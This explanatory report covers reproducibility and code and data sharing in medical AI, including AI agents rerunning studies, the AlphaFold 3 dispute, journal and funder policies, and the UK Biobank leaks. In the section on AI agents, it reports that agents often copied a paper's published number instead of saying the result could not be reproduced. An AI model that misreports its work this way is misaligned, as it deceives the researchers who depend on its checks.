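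Some of the mismatch arises because many of the original studies used an older version of the database, in which admission times differ slightly. Johnson and colleagues considered these differences minor. They did not ask the original authors for help because they wanted to know what a reader could do with the paper alone.

Only three of the 28 studies had public code. A selection script would have answered nearly all of these questions, even if it no longer ran, because people could still read it. The laboratory behind MIMIC maintains a public collection of scripts for common steps such as extracting data. But *Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health* (2025) still lists inconsistent patient definitions among the main obstacles to reproducing work on the database.

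### Reruns with and without the code

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) examined how much shared code helps by trying to reproduce published results. They chose 30 highly cited AI studies from 2012, 2014 and 2016, most of them from outside medicine. They excluded eight that needed new data or special hardware, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22. Where the original team had released only data, Gundersen's team wrote the code themselves, so those attempts were reimplementations rather than reruns.

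| Released by the original team | Studies | Fully reproduced | Partly reproduced | Failed | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

They therefore reproduced 86% of the studies at least partly when they had code and data, and 33% when they had only data. The sample is tiny, and with six successes in seven attempts, the true rate with code and data could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to nearly 100%. If code made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this wide about 6% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. Teams that release their code may also be more careful in other ways, which would widen the gap.

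The definition of success was also generous. Gundersen and colleagues called a study fully reproduced if every experiment they completed supported the original conclusion, even if they completed only one of ten, as happened in one case. They called a study partly reproduced if a single experiment agreed. One partly reproduced study contained 68 experiments, of which they completed about eight and matched one. They completed every experiment in only three studies, none of which had shared code.

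They were surprised that the quality of the code's documentation did not seem to matter. Code that was incomplete, poorly explained or missing its random seeds was rarely associated with failure, and they concluded that sharing some code is enough. That conclusion seems too strong, because only studies that share code can have these problems, and six of the seven that shared it were successes. With only one failure in that group, almost no fault in the code could have shown a link with failure.

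Gundersen and colleagues' finding about data is more convincing. In five studies the dataset available online did not match the one in the paper, and in four the authors had not said how they divided the data for training and testing. Gundersen and colleagues reproduced none of these, even partly. Johnson and colleagues also found that the difficulty in intensive care studies was establishing exactly which data the authors had used.

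### Private data

Gundersen and colleagues could leave out studies with closed data, but doing the same in medicine would exclude most of the field. In *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide*, Wu, Wu and Sun (2026) searched 528 papers from three conferences on AI in health and 2,082 papers from PubMed, all published between 2018 and 2024. They report that 74% either used private data or did not share code. Between 60% and 70% of the conference papers mentioned a well-known public dataset, compared with about 25% of the PubMed papers. Fewer than 20% of the PubMed papers linked to code.

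These figures come from keyword searches for the names of well-known datasets and code-hosting sites. When Wu and colleagues read 30 of the papers, half used public data, while the keywords had detected only a third. So 74% is probably too high, though the true figure is unlikely to be low.

They also found that papers with both public data and shared code had on average 110% more citations than papers with neither. They present this as a reward for openness, but it could equally be because the public datasets are popular or because better-known groups share more.

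An earlier review by McDermott and colleagues, published in 2021, examined the same topic with roughly a tenth as many papers. It defined reproducibility broadly, to include whether results hold on resampled data and in new settings. Wu and colleagues concentrate on rerunning the original code because that has to come first. Without the code and data, outsiders can hardly investigate why a model does worse in a new setting. That is mostly right, although the Dresden team was able to test the clot detector on new patients with only the finished model.

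### TRIPOD-Code

Sounack and colleagues did their review as the first stage of developing a new guideline, TRIPOD-Code. Under TRIPOD+AI, authors should state whether their code is available, but the guideline does not cover what a repository should contain. Pollard, Sounack and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-Code) for code repositories*, describe how they will develop TRIPOD-Code to cover this.

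After the review, the organisers plan to invite at least 200 people, including researchers, journal editors, funders, regulators and patients, to rate possible checklist items. Participants will rate the items anonymously in up to three rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Items that at least 70% support will go to a meeting of about 15 participants plus the organisers, where the same threshold will apply to the vote. Authors and reviewers will then try out a draft of the checklist.

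The checklist will cover software dependencies, licences, and whether the code is tested and organised into reusable parts. It applies to code for cleaning data and for building and evaluating models. Pollard and colleagues treat releasing a trained model as a separate matter and do not require authors to publish patient data. Where the data must stay private, they recommend adding artificial or sample data. About 37% of the repositories in the review included some real or sample data.

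In November 2026, *AI helps researchers investigate how thousands of medical studies share code* (Deborah, 2026) described the TRIPOD-Code checklist as still in development. Because it will be a reporting guideline, its effect will depend on whether journals require it. It would probably help most by getting authors to publish the script that selects their patients. Tidy code would also help, but it matters less because outsiders are getting much better at repairing untidy code.

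### What AI agents can rerun

AI agents, which are language models that can run commands, read the error messages and try again, can now do much of that repair work without a person. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the original code and data from 54 social-science papers to reproduce 221 results. Claude Code got 93.4% of the results right and Codex 62.1%. In 2024, the best agent scored 19% on the hardest tasks in CORE-Bench, an earlier test of rerunning published code, but Salunkhe and colleagues say that recent models have effectively solved that test.

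The social-science code had many of the faults that Sounack and colleagues describe, including missing packages, hard-coded file paths and incompatible software versions. Claude Code got past these problems every time without help. However, Alizadeh and colleagues had chosen results that people could already reproduce, so the 93.4% figure measures the agent's skill rather than how often social-science results can be reproduced.

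In the same experiment, ten of the results could not be reproduced because necessary code or data was missing. Both agents recognised all ten when they had only the files. When they could also read the paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these ten fell to 63% and Codex's to 90%, because the agents tended to copy the published number instead of reporting that they could not reproduce it. It would be better to hide the published results from an agent used as a checker.

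Agents do worse when authors release less. Salunkhe and colleagues asked four models to reproduce one central result from each of 100 NeurIPS papers. The best model for each kind of release succeeded on 41% of papers with code, data and weights, 27% of those without weights, and 15% of those without code. The models were mostly small or freely downloadable, and each had only one attempt, so the strongest current agents would probably do better. Gundersen and colleagues found the same pattern in a much smaller sample.

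Full reproduction is also rare in broader tests. In *PAPERBENCHX*, Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) report that the best of ten agent set-ups fully reproduced 13 of 93 tasks from 12 research areas and was weakest at validating its own results. The proportion was similar at a 19-day public event in which 1,221 people used agents to check papers from another machine-learning conference. They examined 2,226 papers and fully reproduced 266, or 12%, as Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. At least one claim held up in 51% of the papers, and at least one was refuted or disputed in 23%. Separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so a single agent's verdict is not very reliable.

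Agent errors do not explain all of this disagreement, since competent analysts also make different choices when they aren't told exactly how the original analysis was done. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) describes a language model that reanalysed the data from 180 studies. Where it produced a usable estimate, it reached the original conclusion in 80% of cases but recovered nearly the same effect size in only 24%. On a subset that people had also reanalysed, the people matched the effect size in 28% of studies and the model in 40%.

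The most relevant evidence for medicine comes from a study of 20 published papers based on SEER, a US cancer registry. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write new code for each paper. Most of the papers describe trends in cancer rates and survival, which are simpler to recalculate than a machine-learning model. The agent came within 5% of the published figure, or reached the same qualitative finding, for 77.4% of 2,190 claims. The rate varied from 53% for a paper on cervical cancer to 99.5% for one on bone tumours. The agent had access to the papers, including the results it was trying to reproduce, though a second agent checked its methods.

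The team also had agents vary the analysis, for example by defining a cancer differently, to see whether conclusions changed. The agents flagged possible major changes in 55 of the 579 findings that the first agent had reproduced completely. A co-author with medical training examined ten flagged cases. In nine, the alternative analysis was less defensible than the original or made little difference, and the tenth needs a statistician. So the agents can produce a shortlist, but most of the flagged cases seem to be false positives.

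Liu and colleagues attribute 251 of the 420 claims that the agent could not reproduce to problems with the data, 48 to the agent's own mistakes and 47 to papers that did not specify the analysis well enough. People had already put considerable effort into assembling 39 data tables and 40 manuals and other documents for the agent, but some records were still unavailable. For example, the registry dropped Detroit from its releases in 2022, and nobody can now reconstruct the exact set of patients that earlier studies drew from some of its older datasets.

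## AlphaFold 3 and the code and data rules of journals

TRIPOD-Code will depend on journals, which do not always enforce the rules they already have. In May 2024 *Nature* published a paper on AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, without the program's code. Google DeepMind built the program with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company spun off from DeepMind. The journal's written policy required authors to make code and data "promptly available to readers without undue qualifications", according to an essay in the online science magazine Undark (2024).

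### What DeepMind published

A protein is a long chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and many drugs work by binding to a pocket in that shape. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind released with its code and weights in 2021, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. AlphaFold 3 also handles DNA, RNA, ions and ligands (small molecules that bind to a protein, including many drugs), and predicts the position of each atom in the combined structure.

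In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) tested the program on PoseBusters, a public set of 428 proteins with ligands attached. A prediction counted as correct if the ligand's atoms were on average within 2 ångströms of their true positions, a distance slightly longer than a typical chemical bond. AlphaFold 3 did far better than standard docking software, even though only the docking software starts from the solved structure of the protein. To prevent leakage, the team trained a separate version only on structures released by 30 September 2019, before any of the test structures were released, but they did not remove test cases that closely resembled older structures.

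The AlphaFold 3 paper disclosed a lot by the standards of medical AI. All the training data were public, mostly from the Protein Data Bank, an open archive of experimentally measured structures. The paper also provided the model's predictions for the PoseBusters benchmark, so readers could recalculate the model's score on it. But it provided pseudocode instead of code. Pseudocode describes a program step by step, but a computer can't run it.

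Anyone who wanted a new prediction had to use DeepMind's website. At first it accepted ten requests a day, for non-commercial purposes only, and offered a fixed list of ligands. Outsiders therefore could not test the paper's most valuable claim, which was about drug-like molecules, on molecules they chose themselves.

### The open letter and the editors' defence

Roland Dunbrack, one of the paper's reviewers, repeatedly asked for the code and did not get it. He told the editors that publishing without it would be a mistake. GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst* reports that *Nature* then published the revised paper without giving him a chance to review it, although he had contacted the journal several times.

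Within a week, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues, a group that included Dunbrack, protested in an open letter titled *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. More than 1,000 scientists had signed it by the end of May. They mainly objected that *Nature* had not enforced its written policies, including one on reviewers' access to code. They also argued that ten predictions a day were too few to verify such broad claims. Turning the pseudocode into working code would take months, they said, and without proper access to the original, a team could not be sure that its version behaved the same way. They accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but thought that work disclosed only to this extent belonged on a company website.

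Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, defended the decision in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). She described the policy as making code available "upon reasonable request", which is weaker than the wording Undark quotes. She said editors consider many factors, including biosecurity, and look for alternatives such as pseudocode when code has to stay private.

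Biosecurity is a weak explanation for the decision. GEN reports that John Jumper, a senior author of the paper, told the press that the companies had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed the marginal risks. That judgement may have applied only to the website, but letting one reviewer see the code in confidence would have added almost no risk. DeepMind's own explanation was partly commercial. According to *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, a *Nature* news report reposted by Human Progress, the company initially said that a website struck the right balance between access for researchers and its commercial interests. Isomorphic Labs was already using the model to design drugs.

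### What testers could do before and after the release

DeepMind soon promised to release the model for academic use within six months, and did so on 11 November 2024 (The Decoder, *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use*, 2024). *Nature* added a notice to the paper later that month. *Addendum* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes the release as "inference code", meaning the code that runs the finished model. The release does not include the code used to train the model.

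Under the terms in Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, researchers must apply for the weights separately from the code, and the company grants access at its "sole discretion". By mid-2026 the code's licence permitted commercial use, but the weights were still for non-commercial use only.

| | Website only, from May 2024 | Code and weights, from November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of predictions | 10 a day at first, later 20 | As many as the tester's computers can handle |
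| Ligands | A fixed list | Any small molecule |
| Control over inputs | Limited | Testers can supply their own related proteins and known structures as guides |
| Who can use it | Non-commercial users | Non-commercial researchers whom Google approves |
| Retraining with the original code | Impossible | Impossible |

The website was enough for one useful independent test. CASP is a blind contest in which teams predict structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. Its 2024 round took place before anyone could run AlphaFold 3 on their own computers, so the organisers used the website as a baseline. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* (Abriata and Dal Peraro, 2025) reports that AlphaFold 3 came second at predicting the parts of single proteins and was practically indistinguishable from the best expert teams. A group that relied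 mainly on other methods did significantly better on antibodies bound to their targets. Outsiders can therefore learn a good deal about a closed system if they have some access to it and new cases to test it on.

Testing AlphaFold 3's ligand predictions properly required its code and weights. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) ran AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs on 2,600 structures released after the training cutoff of all four. At ten predictions a day, the AlphaFold 3 website would have taken 260 days, and it would not have accepted many of the ligands.

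For each test case, Škrinjar and colleagues looked for the most similar structure in the training data, comparing both the pocket and the ligand's position in it. All four programs did worse as similarity decreased. AlphaFold 3 did slightly better than the others, but Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that such programs "largely memorize ligand poses from their training data". The programs usually found the right pocket but put the ligand in the wrong position within it.

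A test set can consist entirely of structures newer than the training data and still include many near-copies of older ones, which is close to leakage. Abramson and colleagues filtered some of their other tests for similarity, for instance by excluding proteins that shared more than 40% of their sequence with a training protein. Škrinjar and colleagues found that this threshold misses many proteins with the same fold, pocket and way of binding. Readers could have looked for the problem in the published PoseBusters predictions, since the training data were public, but 428 cases are few to divide by similarity.

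*Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* reports better results for a single well-studied enzyme, Mac1. AlphaFold 3 put 94% of the tested ligands in roughly the right part of the enzyme's pocket, compared with 83% for docking software, and it could accurately place ligands unlike those in its training data. But because every case involved the same enzyme, the result is only limited evidence of how well AlphaFold 3 handles unfamiliar pockets. The model is probably more useful for improving a drug for a familiar target than for starting on a new one.

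The pseudocode was more useful than the open letter suggested. The three other programs that Škrinjar and colleagues tested have designs very similar to AlphaFold 3's and came close to its accuracy. Voets and colleagues had much less success rebuilding Google's retinal model, and one likely reason for the difference is that AlphaFold 3's training data were public.

Still, the copies differ from the original. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* describes OpenFold3, a reconstruction of AlphaFold 3 that a consortium led by Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University launched in October 2025. Woody Sherman, who chairs the consortium's executive committee, said that some of AlphaFold 3's technical settings are missing from both its code and the paper's supplement, and that differences between the two models remain. Unlike AlphaFold 3, OpenFold3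 is free for commercial use, and five drug companies are training it further on their private data.

Some researchers still treated AlphaFold 3 as closed long after the release. *PepScorer::RMSD*, which presents a method for judging how short protein fragments bind, left AlphaFold 3 out of a 2025 comparison on the grounds that it was not open-source and its website allowed only 30 jobs a day. By then anyone could download the code, though not the weights. DeepMind has since dissolved its AlphaFold team, but Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed* reports that outside groups are continuing the work with their own versions.

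### What journals require now

Some journals require authors to release their code and data, while others only require a statement about whether readers can get them.

| Journal | Code | Data | Exceptions | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature Portfolio, including *npj Digital Medicine* | Statement required, release encouraged | Statement required, release compulsory for some types | Privacy, legal or ethical concerns | Reviewers must have access to new code and can ask for data |
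| *Science* | Release required | Release required | Security and privacy, among others | The journal has measured compliance in its published papers |
| *PLOS Medicine*, *PLOS Biology*, *PLOS Computational Biology* | Release required | Release required | Authors must explain any restriction | Editors assess exceptions at *Biology* and *Computational Biology* |
| *The BMJ* | Release required | Release required for trials | Privacy and permissions for other data | The journal publishes the code file with the paper |
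| JAMA Network, *NEJM AI*, *The Lancet Digital Health* (minimum for trials) | No general requirement | Statement required | Authors can decline to share | Editors can check that the statement is there |

Springer Nature publishes *Nature* and the related journals in Nature Portfolio. Under its *Our Code Policy*, submitting a paper implies that any researcher will be able to get the new code freely, but authors who cannot share it publicly may state restrictions. The Nature Portfolio journals also require authors to submit code for peer review. A paper like AlphaFold 3's could therefore appear without public code, but the reviewers should have access to it. Springer Nature's *Research data policy* requires public release only for certain types of data and encourages it for the rest.

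*Science* requires all data and code to be in the paper or in a permanent public repository, with exceptions for reasons such as security and privacy (*Leveraging metrics to drive data sharing at the Science journals*, 2025).

The PLOS journals have recently become stricter. *PLOS Medicine* used to expect authors to share code, but its *Code Sharing Guidance* (2026) requires it for papers submitted since 22 April 2026. One of the guidance's model statements lets a university committee decide who may see the code. At *PLOS Biology*, editors may reject a paper if its code is essential and the authors cannot share it, according to PLOS's *Code availability*. If a restriction comes to light after publication, PLOS's *Code Availability* allows *PLOS Computational Biology* to issue a correction, contact the authors' employers and funders or, in extreme cases, retract the paper.

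*Mandatory data and code sharing for research published by The BMJ* (2024) announced that every research paper must be submitted with its analytical code. The journal keeps the code permanently alongside the paper, so it remains available if an outside repository disappears. The journal's data-sharing rule covers only trials so far, because data from patient registries and other observational sources are often subject to privacy and permission restrictions. The publisher's other journals require a data statement, but their further requirements vary.

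The JAMA Network journals, *NEJM AI* and *The Lancet Digital Health* come from publishers whose leading journals belong to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. The committee requires reports of clinical trials to state whether the authors will share data, but it does not require them to share data or code. Individual journals can ask for more. Most studies of medical AI are not trials, so the rule does not cover them.

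Publishers have also tried to make their instructions clearer. In September 2026, STM, the publishers' trade association, issued its *Medical Data Sharing Guidance*, which includes wording that journals can adopt. It recommends that journals explain what counts as data, how authors can apply for an exception, and how reviewers can see private data in confidence. It also warns that details such as sex, ethnicity and location can identify people in a small group even without their names. The guidance is voluntary, so publishers can still set their own policies.

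### What reporting guidelines add

Many medical journals also ask authors to follow a reporting guideline. Because items 18e and 18f of TRIPOD+AI ask only for a statement about data and code, authors who write that neither is available have complied in full. Other guidelines cover other kinds of study:

- CONSORT-AI is for randomized trials of AI systems. It asks, among other things, which version of the system the trial used and whether readers can get access to it.
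- STARD-AI is for studies of how accurately an AI system diagnoses a condition.
- TRIPOD-LLM is for studies of large language models in health care.

These guidelines can prompt authors to describe details they would otherwise omit, such as how they selected patients. Johnson and colleagues' work on intensive-care studies showed how much those details matter. The guidelines also make refusals to share visible. But outsiders cannot rerun a study from a completed checklist, and an editor who ticks off the items has not tested whether the answers are true.

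### Whether the rules work

Promises to share data on request are rarely kept. *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement* (Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak, 2022) examined 1,792 papers whose authors had said they were willing to share. When contacted, about 7% supplied the data, and most of the others never replied.

*Science* had a somewhat better record when it required authors to supply data and code on request. In *An empirical analysis of journal policy effectiveness for computational reproducibility*, Stodden, Seiler and Ma (2018) randomly sampled 204 papers published after that rule began in 2011. They obtained materials for 44% and estimated that they could reproduce the findings of 26%.

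*Science* does better on data under its current rule, but gaps remain. STM's *Driving data sharing at the Science family journals* reports that every paper in the period examined had a data statement, and 69% shared data online or in the supplement. But authors did not routinely provide the numbers behind their graphs, and many did not share code that readers would need.

Papers may omit a required data statement if nobody checks for it. *Extent of open science practices in the reporting of real world evidence research* (Liu, Jorm and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 papers based on routine health records in a journal that requires such a statement. Only 14 had one, and only six of those explained how to get access to the data. None linked to its code. One had put the code in a supplement, but the link no longer worked.

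The clearest comparison of data sharing before and after a mandate comes from psychology. *Data availability, reusability, and analytic reproducibility* (Hardwicke et al., 2018) studied the journal *Cognition*, which began requiring authors to share data in 2015. The proportion of papers stating that their data were available rose from 25% to 78%. Among those papers, the proportion with usable data rose from 22% to 62%. Psychologists were becoming more open at the time, so the rule may not account for all of this large increase.

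Hardwicke and colleagues then tried to recalculate the main results of 35 papers with usable data. They succeeded fully for 22, though for half of those they needed the authors' help. In each of the other 13, at least one number did not match even with that help. The mandate made it possible to find these discrepancies but did not prevent their publication.

### The case for exceptions

Patient privacy is the strongest reason for an exception, but, as Haibe-Kains and colleagues argued in the dispute with Google, it applies mainly to data and not to code. Authors can still explain how other researchers can apply for private records. (Funders and databases such as UK Biobank have their own rules on such access.)

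Misuse is a more serious concern for a model that could help somebody design a dangerous molecule, but the risk of full public release is not a good reason to withhold everything from everyone. A journal can ask for staged access, in which the code is public and only approved researchers can get the weights, as DeepMind eventually arranged for AlphaFold 3. Reviewers can work under a confidentiality agreement.

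The commercial argument is harder to settle. GEN describes an editorial in which *Nature* said that most of the world's research is privately funded and does not appear in peer-reviewed journals, and that journals should work with companies to publish more of it. This argument has some merit, since DeepMind could have kept AlphaFold 3 secret, and the pseudocode it released helped other groups build their own versions.

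The critics replied that *Nature* was applying a double standard, since academics have to supply their code. Anshul Kundaje, a geneticist at Stanford University, called the paper an advertisement. The essay in Undark proposed that DeepMind should have posted the paper as a preprint, without peer review, and waited to publish it in a journal until it was ready to release the materials. That seems better, because other groups would have had the same pseudocode on the same day, and DeepMind would have had a reason to release the code sooner if it wanted the journal's endorsement.

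## UK Biobank and the data-sharing rules of funders

Funders can set conditions for sharing code and data before the research starts, and they can stop paying researchers who ignore those conditions. Journals can ask for code and data only once a paper exists. By then the patients may have signed consent forms that rule out sharing, and the person who wrote the code may have left.

### What funders ask

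The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research, has required a plan for sharing data since January 2023. Its Data Management and Sharing Policy covers all NIH-funded research that will generate scientific data, whereas an earlier rule applied only to grants of at least $500,000 a year. Applicants must state in the plan which data they will share, where and when. They should share the data no later than publication or the end of the grant, whichever comes first.

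The NIH defines scientific data as recorded facts good enough to "validate and replicate research findings", whether or not the researchers publish the data. The definition excludes laboratory notebooks and physical samples.

The NIH lets researchers withhold data if the participants' consent does not allow sharing, if sharing may endanger participants' privacy even after researchers remove identifying details, or if a law or an agreement with a partner forbids it. The NIH does not accept as reasons that a dataset is too small, that few people are likely to want it, or that no suitable repository exists.

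NIH staff assess the data-sharing plan before they award the grant, and it then becomes a condition of the award. Researchers report each year on whether they are following it, and those who don't may lose the grant or find it harder to get another. These checks cover whether researchers shared what they promised, and don't require anyone to recalculate a result from the shared data.

The policy requires much less for code than for data. Applicants must name any special software that others would need to use the data, but they don't have to release their own analysis code, and the definition of scientific data does not mention trained models. A team that deposited every scan could therefore comply while keeping its training code and weights private.

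Three European funders have comparable rules: Wellcome, a charitable foundation in London; UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the British government's main research funder; and Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme.

| Funder | Data plan | Code | Restrictions on data |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | With every application for research that will generate data | Researchers name the tools needed to use the data | Consent, privacy, law or existing agreements |
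| Wellcome | For projects that will produce significant data, software or materials | Researchers release original software needed to replicate the analysis when they publish | Researchers must justify them |
| UKRI | Depends on which of its research councils pays | No general requirement | Papers need a statement about access even if the data are closed |
| Horizon Europe | Early in the project | Researchers describe the tools needed to reuse or validate the data | Privacy, security or commercial interests, among others |

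Wellcome's rule is the most useful of the four for checking a machine-learning result, because it covers the analysis code. All four funders let researchers restrict data to protect privacy, so in practice most patient records are placed under controlled access instead of being published.

In the United States, an executive order of May 2025, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, goes further on code but applies to federal agencies. It tells them to publish, as far as the law allows, the data, models and source code behind scientific information that is likely to have a substantial effect on policy. The order covers material that the agencies themselves hold, so it does not require the typical NIH-funded team to release its code. The White House issued guidance that June, and the NIH and other agencies published plans for carrying out the order in August. Many scientists objected to the order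 because it puts political appointees in charge of enforcing scientific standards.

### Records uploaded with the code

UK Biobank is a charity that holds genetic, lifestyle and health data on 500,000 British volunteers. Its main funders include Wellcome and the Medical Research Council, which is part of UKRI. More than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries have used the data. For years UK Biobank let approved researchers download records to their own computers, after it had removed names, addresses, exact dates of birth and National Health Service (NHS) numbers. As journals increasingly asked for analysis code, many of these researchers published theirs on GitHub, a code-sharing website, and some uploaded participants' records along with it.

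Researchers can easily publish participants' data by accident when they share code on GitHub. A researcher who uploads a whole folder also uploads any data table stored next to the scripts. Deleting the table later removes it only from the latest version. Git, the program on which GitHub is built, saves every version of the files it tracks, so anybody can still recover the table from the history. Notebooks can expose records too, because researchers often print the first few rows of a table to check that it loaded properly, and the notebook saves them.

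In 2022, UK Biobank first found that researchers had exposed its records online. On 14 March 2026, the *Guardian* reported that this had happened dozens of times. One file contained millions of hospital diagnoses, with dates, for more than 400,000 people, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* (2026).

Rocher and Morley note in a *BMJ* editorial, *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, that UK Biobank had sent GitHub at least 80 legal notices demanding the removal of files. By 23 April the total was 110, covering 197 repositories from 170 developers, according to Rocher's post *UK Biobank health data keeps ending up on GitHub*. About a quarter of the files held genetic data. The post describes the notices as a last resort, for GitHub users whom UK Biobank could not identify and who probably never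 had permission to use the data. If so, the records had already spread beyond approved researchers, and the notices undercount the exposures, because UK Biobank could ask the researchers it knew to delete their files without sending GitHub a notice.

The *Guardian* also tested whether someone could find a particular person in the exposed data. A UK Biobank participant gave a reporter her month and year of birth and details of a major operation. The reporter used these facts to find her hospital diagnoses.

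Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, told participants that "we have no evidence of any of you being unwillingly identified" in 14 years. In *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins*, he argued that the test did not show that confidentiality had failed, because the volunteer had supplied the information herself. He accepted that the risk of identification can never be completely removed, but said that identifying someone would take specific, matching information from another source.

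Identifying someone in the data requires some prior knowledge of them, but relatives, colleagues and former partners often know when a person was born and when they had surgery. The lack of known re-identifications is also weak evidence of safety, since a person who looked up a neighbour's diagnoses would have no reason to tell UK Biobank. Rocher and Morley add that, under British data-protection guidance, records without names still count as personal data if somebody could identify people in them with public resources and standard investigative techniques.

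### Why removing names is not enough

Rough arithmetic shows how little information a search needs. Participants were between 40 and 69 when they joined, according to bne IntelliNews' *UK Biobank data breach sees participant research data listed* (2026). That is a span of 30 years, or about 360 birth months. Dividing the participants by birth month and sex gives groups of about

$$\frac{500{,}000}{360 \times 2} \approx 700$$

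Now suppose that everyone in one of these groups has had one operation, on a random day in a 20-year period. There are about 7,300 days to choose from. The chance that none of the other 699 people had an operation on the same day as the person sought is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{7300}\right)^{699} \approx 0.91$$

Birth month, sex and the date of one operation would single out about nine people in ten. Someone who knew only the month of the operation could make up for not knowing the exact day by knowing the type of operation. If one in 50 people with the same birth month and sex had a hip replacement, that would be 14 people spread over 240 months, and the chance that nobody else had theirs in the same month as a given patient is about 95%.

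These figures are approximate because real births and operations are less evenly spread. They also assume that the searcher knows the person took part in UK Biobank. Britain had more than 20 million people in this age range, at least 40 times as many as took part. About 28,000 of them would share a given birth month and sex, and about four of those would have had an operation on any given day. A searcher who didn't know whether the person took part could therefore find a single matching record that belonged to somebody else. A second date, such as that of another hospital stay, would usually show whether the record was the right person's.

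UK Biobank could make such searches harder by giving only the year of each event or by shifting each person's dates by a random amount. Giving only the year would remove the accurate intervals that researchers need to study how quickly a disease follows an operation. Shifting all of a person's dates by the same amount would preserve those intervals, but anyone who knew the gap between two operations could still use it to search.

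### The rules since April 2026

UK Biobank still encourages researchers to publish code, but it now tries to keep participants' data from being published with it. Under its *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories*, researchers had until 30 April 2026 to remove participants' data from their old repositories and register every account they use for public code. Since then, they have had to run an audit tool on new files before posting code on GitHub. They must also take a training course.

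UK Biobank searches GitHub and similar sites every day. A fast scan checks every version of each file for patterns such as participants' ID numbers. AI agents then read the suspicious repositories to judge whether the data are real, and people check the findings. Penalties include permanent bans and legal action, and researchers who fail to report a leak can also lose access. UK Biobank has suspended a major US university because one of its researchers was careless with the data.

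These measures probably prevent many accidents, but the scans can't find copies on private computers. A committee that investigated for UK Biobank (2026) found that about 1,500 institutions could download data before August 2024, when the charity moved nearly all research to its own online platform. About 700 institutions had not confirmed deleting their copies when their contracts ended. The committee expects accidental uploads to stop once researchers no longer have local copies, since no records will be stored beside their code.

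Researchers could not download the original records from the platform, but they could download their results, and no software or person checked whether those files contained records. In April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that its data was for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank found three listings that appeared to offer participants' records. Ian Murray, a British minister, told Parliament that at least one seemed to cover all 500,000 volunteers (*Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*, 2026).

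The UK Biobank committee believes that the sellers altered the records to make them pass as results. In two cases, the hospitals said that someone not registered on the project had used a colleague's account. UK Biobank could not independently verify the hospitals' explanations. It believes that nobody bought the data.

At the government's request, UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April and ended all analyses running on it. It told researchers to expect access again in early May, then moved the date to September. Collins wrote on 22 October that an outside security company had approved the platform, but in mid-November UK Biobank was still waiting for permission from the government and the bodies that supply health data, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The University of Manchester's notice for a users' meeting on 16 December, *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting*,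 describes the dataset as reopening in stages.

For more than six months, the closure also prevented outsiders who had not already downloaded the data from rerunning published UK Biobank studies, even if the authors had released complete, working code.

### Checking a result without publishing the records

Under controlled access, the older arrangement, approved researchers sign a contract and receive a copy of the records. This allows almost any check, including rerunning the code, writing new code, looking for duplicate patients and examining the cases the model got wrong. Johnson and colleagues could test 28 intensive-care studies because the MIMIC database works this way. The drawback is that the data's owner has to trust every institution with a copy, and UK Biobank's 700 missing confirmations show how hard it is to get copies back.

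On a secure platform, someone checking a study works on the data owner's computers and takes away only results. Jefferson and Smith (2026), in *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident*, estimate that Britain has about 100 such platforms for health data. Many follow the Five Safes framework, which covers the researchers, projects, data, work setting and results. Most have an "airlock", a check on every file before it leaves. Jefferson and Smith think UK Biobank lagged behind on these checks. However, no standard required it to do better, and they want independent accreditation for all such platforms.

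Nearly 5,000 people use UK Biobank's platform each month, and checking their files by hand in an airlock would take about 80 full-time staff. According to UK Biobank's *UKB-RAP*, researchers will therefore be unable to download any results at first. A manual service with limited capacity will follow, and UK Biobank hopes to have an automated one by early 2027. UK Biobank will withhold new health records, including those from family doctors, until the checks are in place.

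Anyone checking a result also has to get the original team's code onto the platform. Under the conditions in UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, the charity will restrict downloads, and also uploads from untrusted sources. The upload restrictions are a sensible protection against malicious software, but they could slow a rerun that depends on dozens of outside packages. UK Biobank could help by keeping approved copies of published analysis code on the platform, in the software environment where it originally ran.

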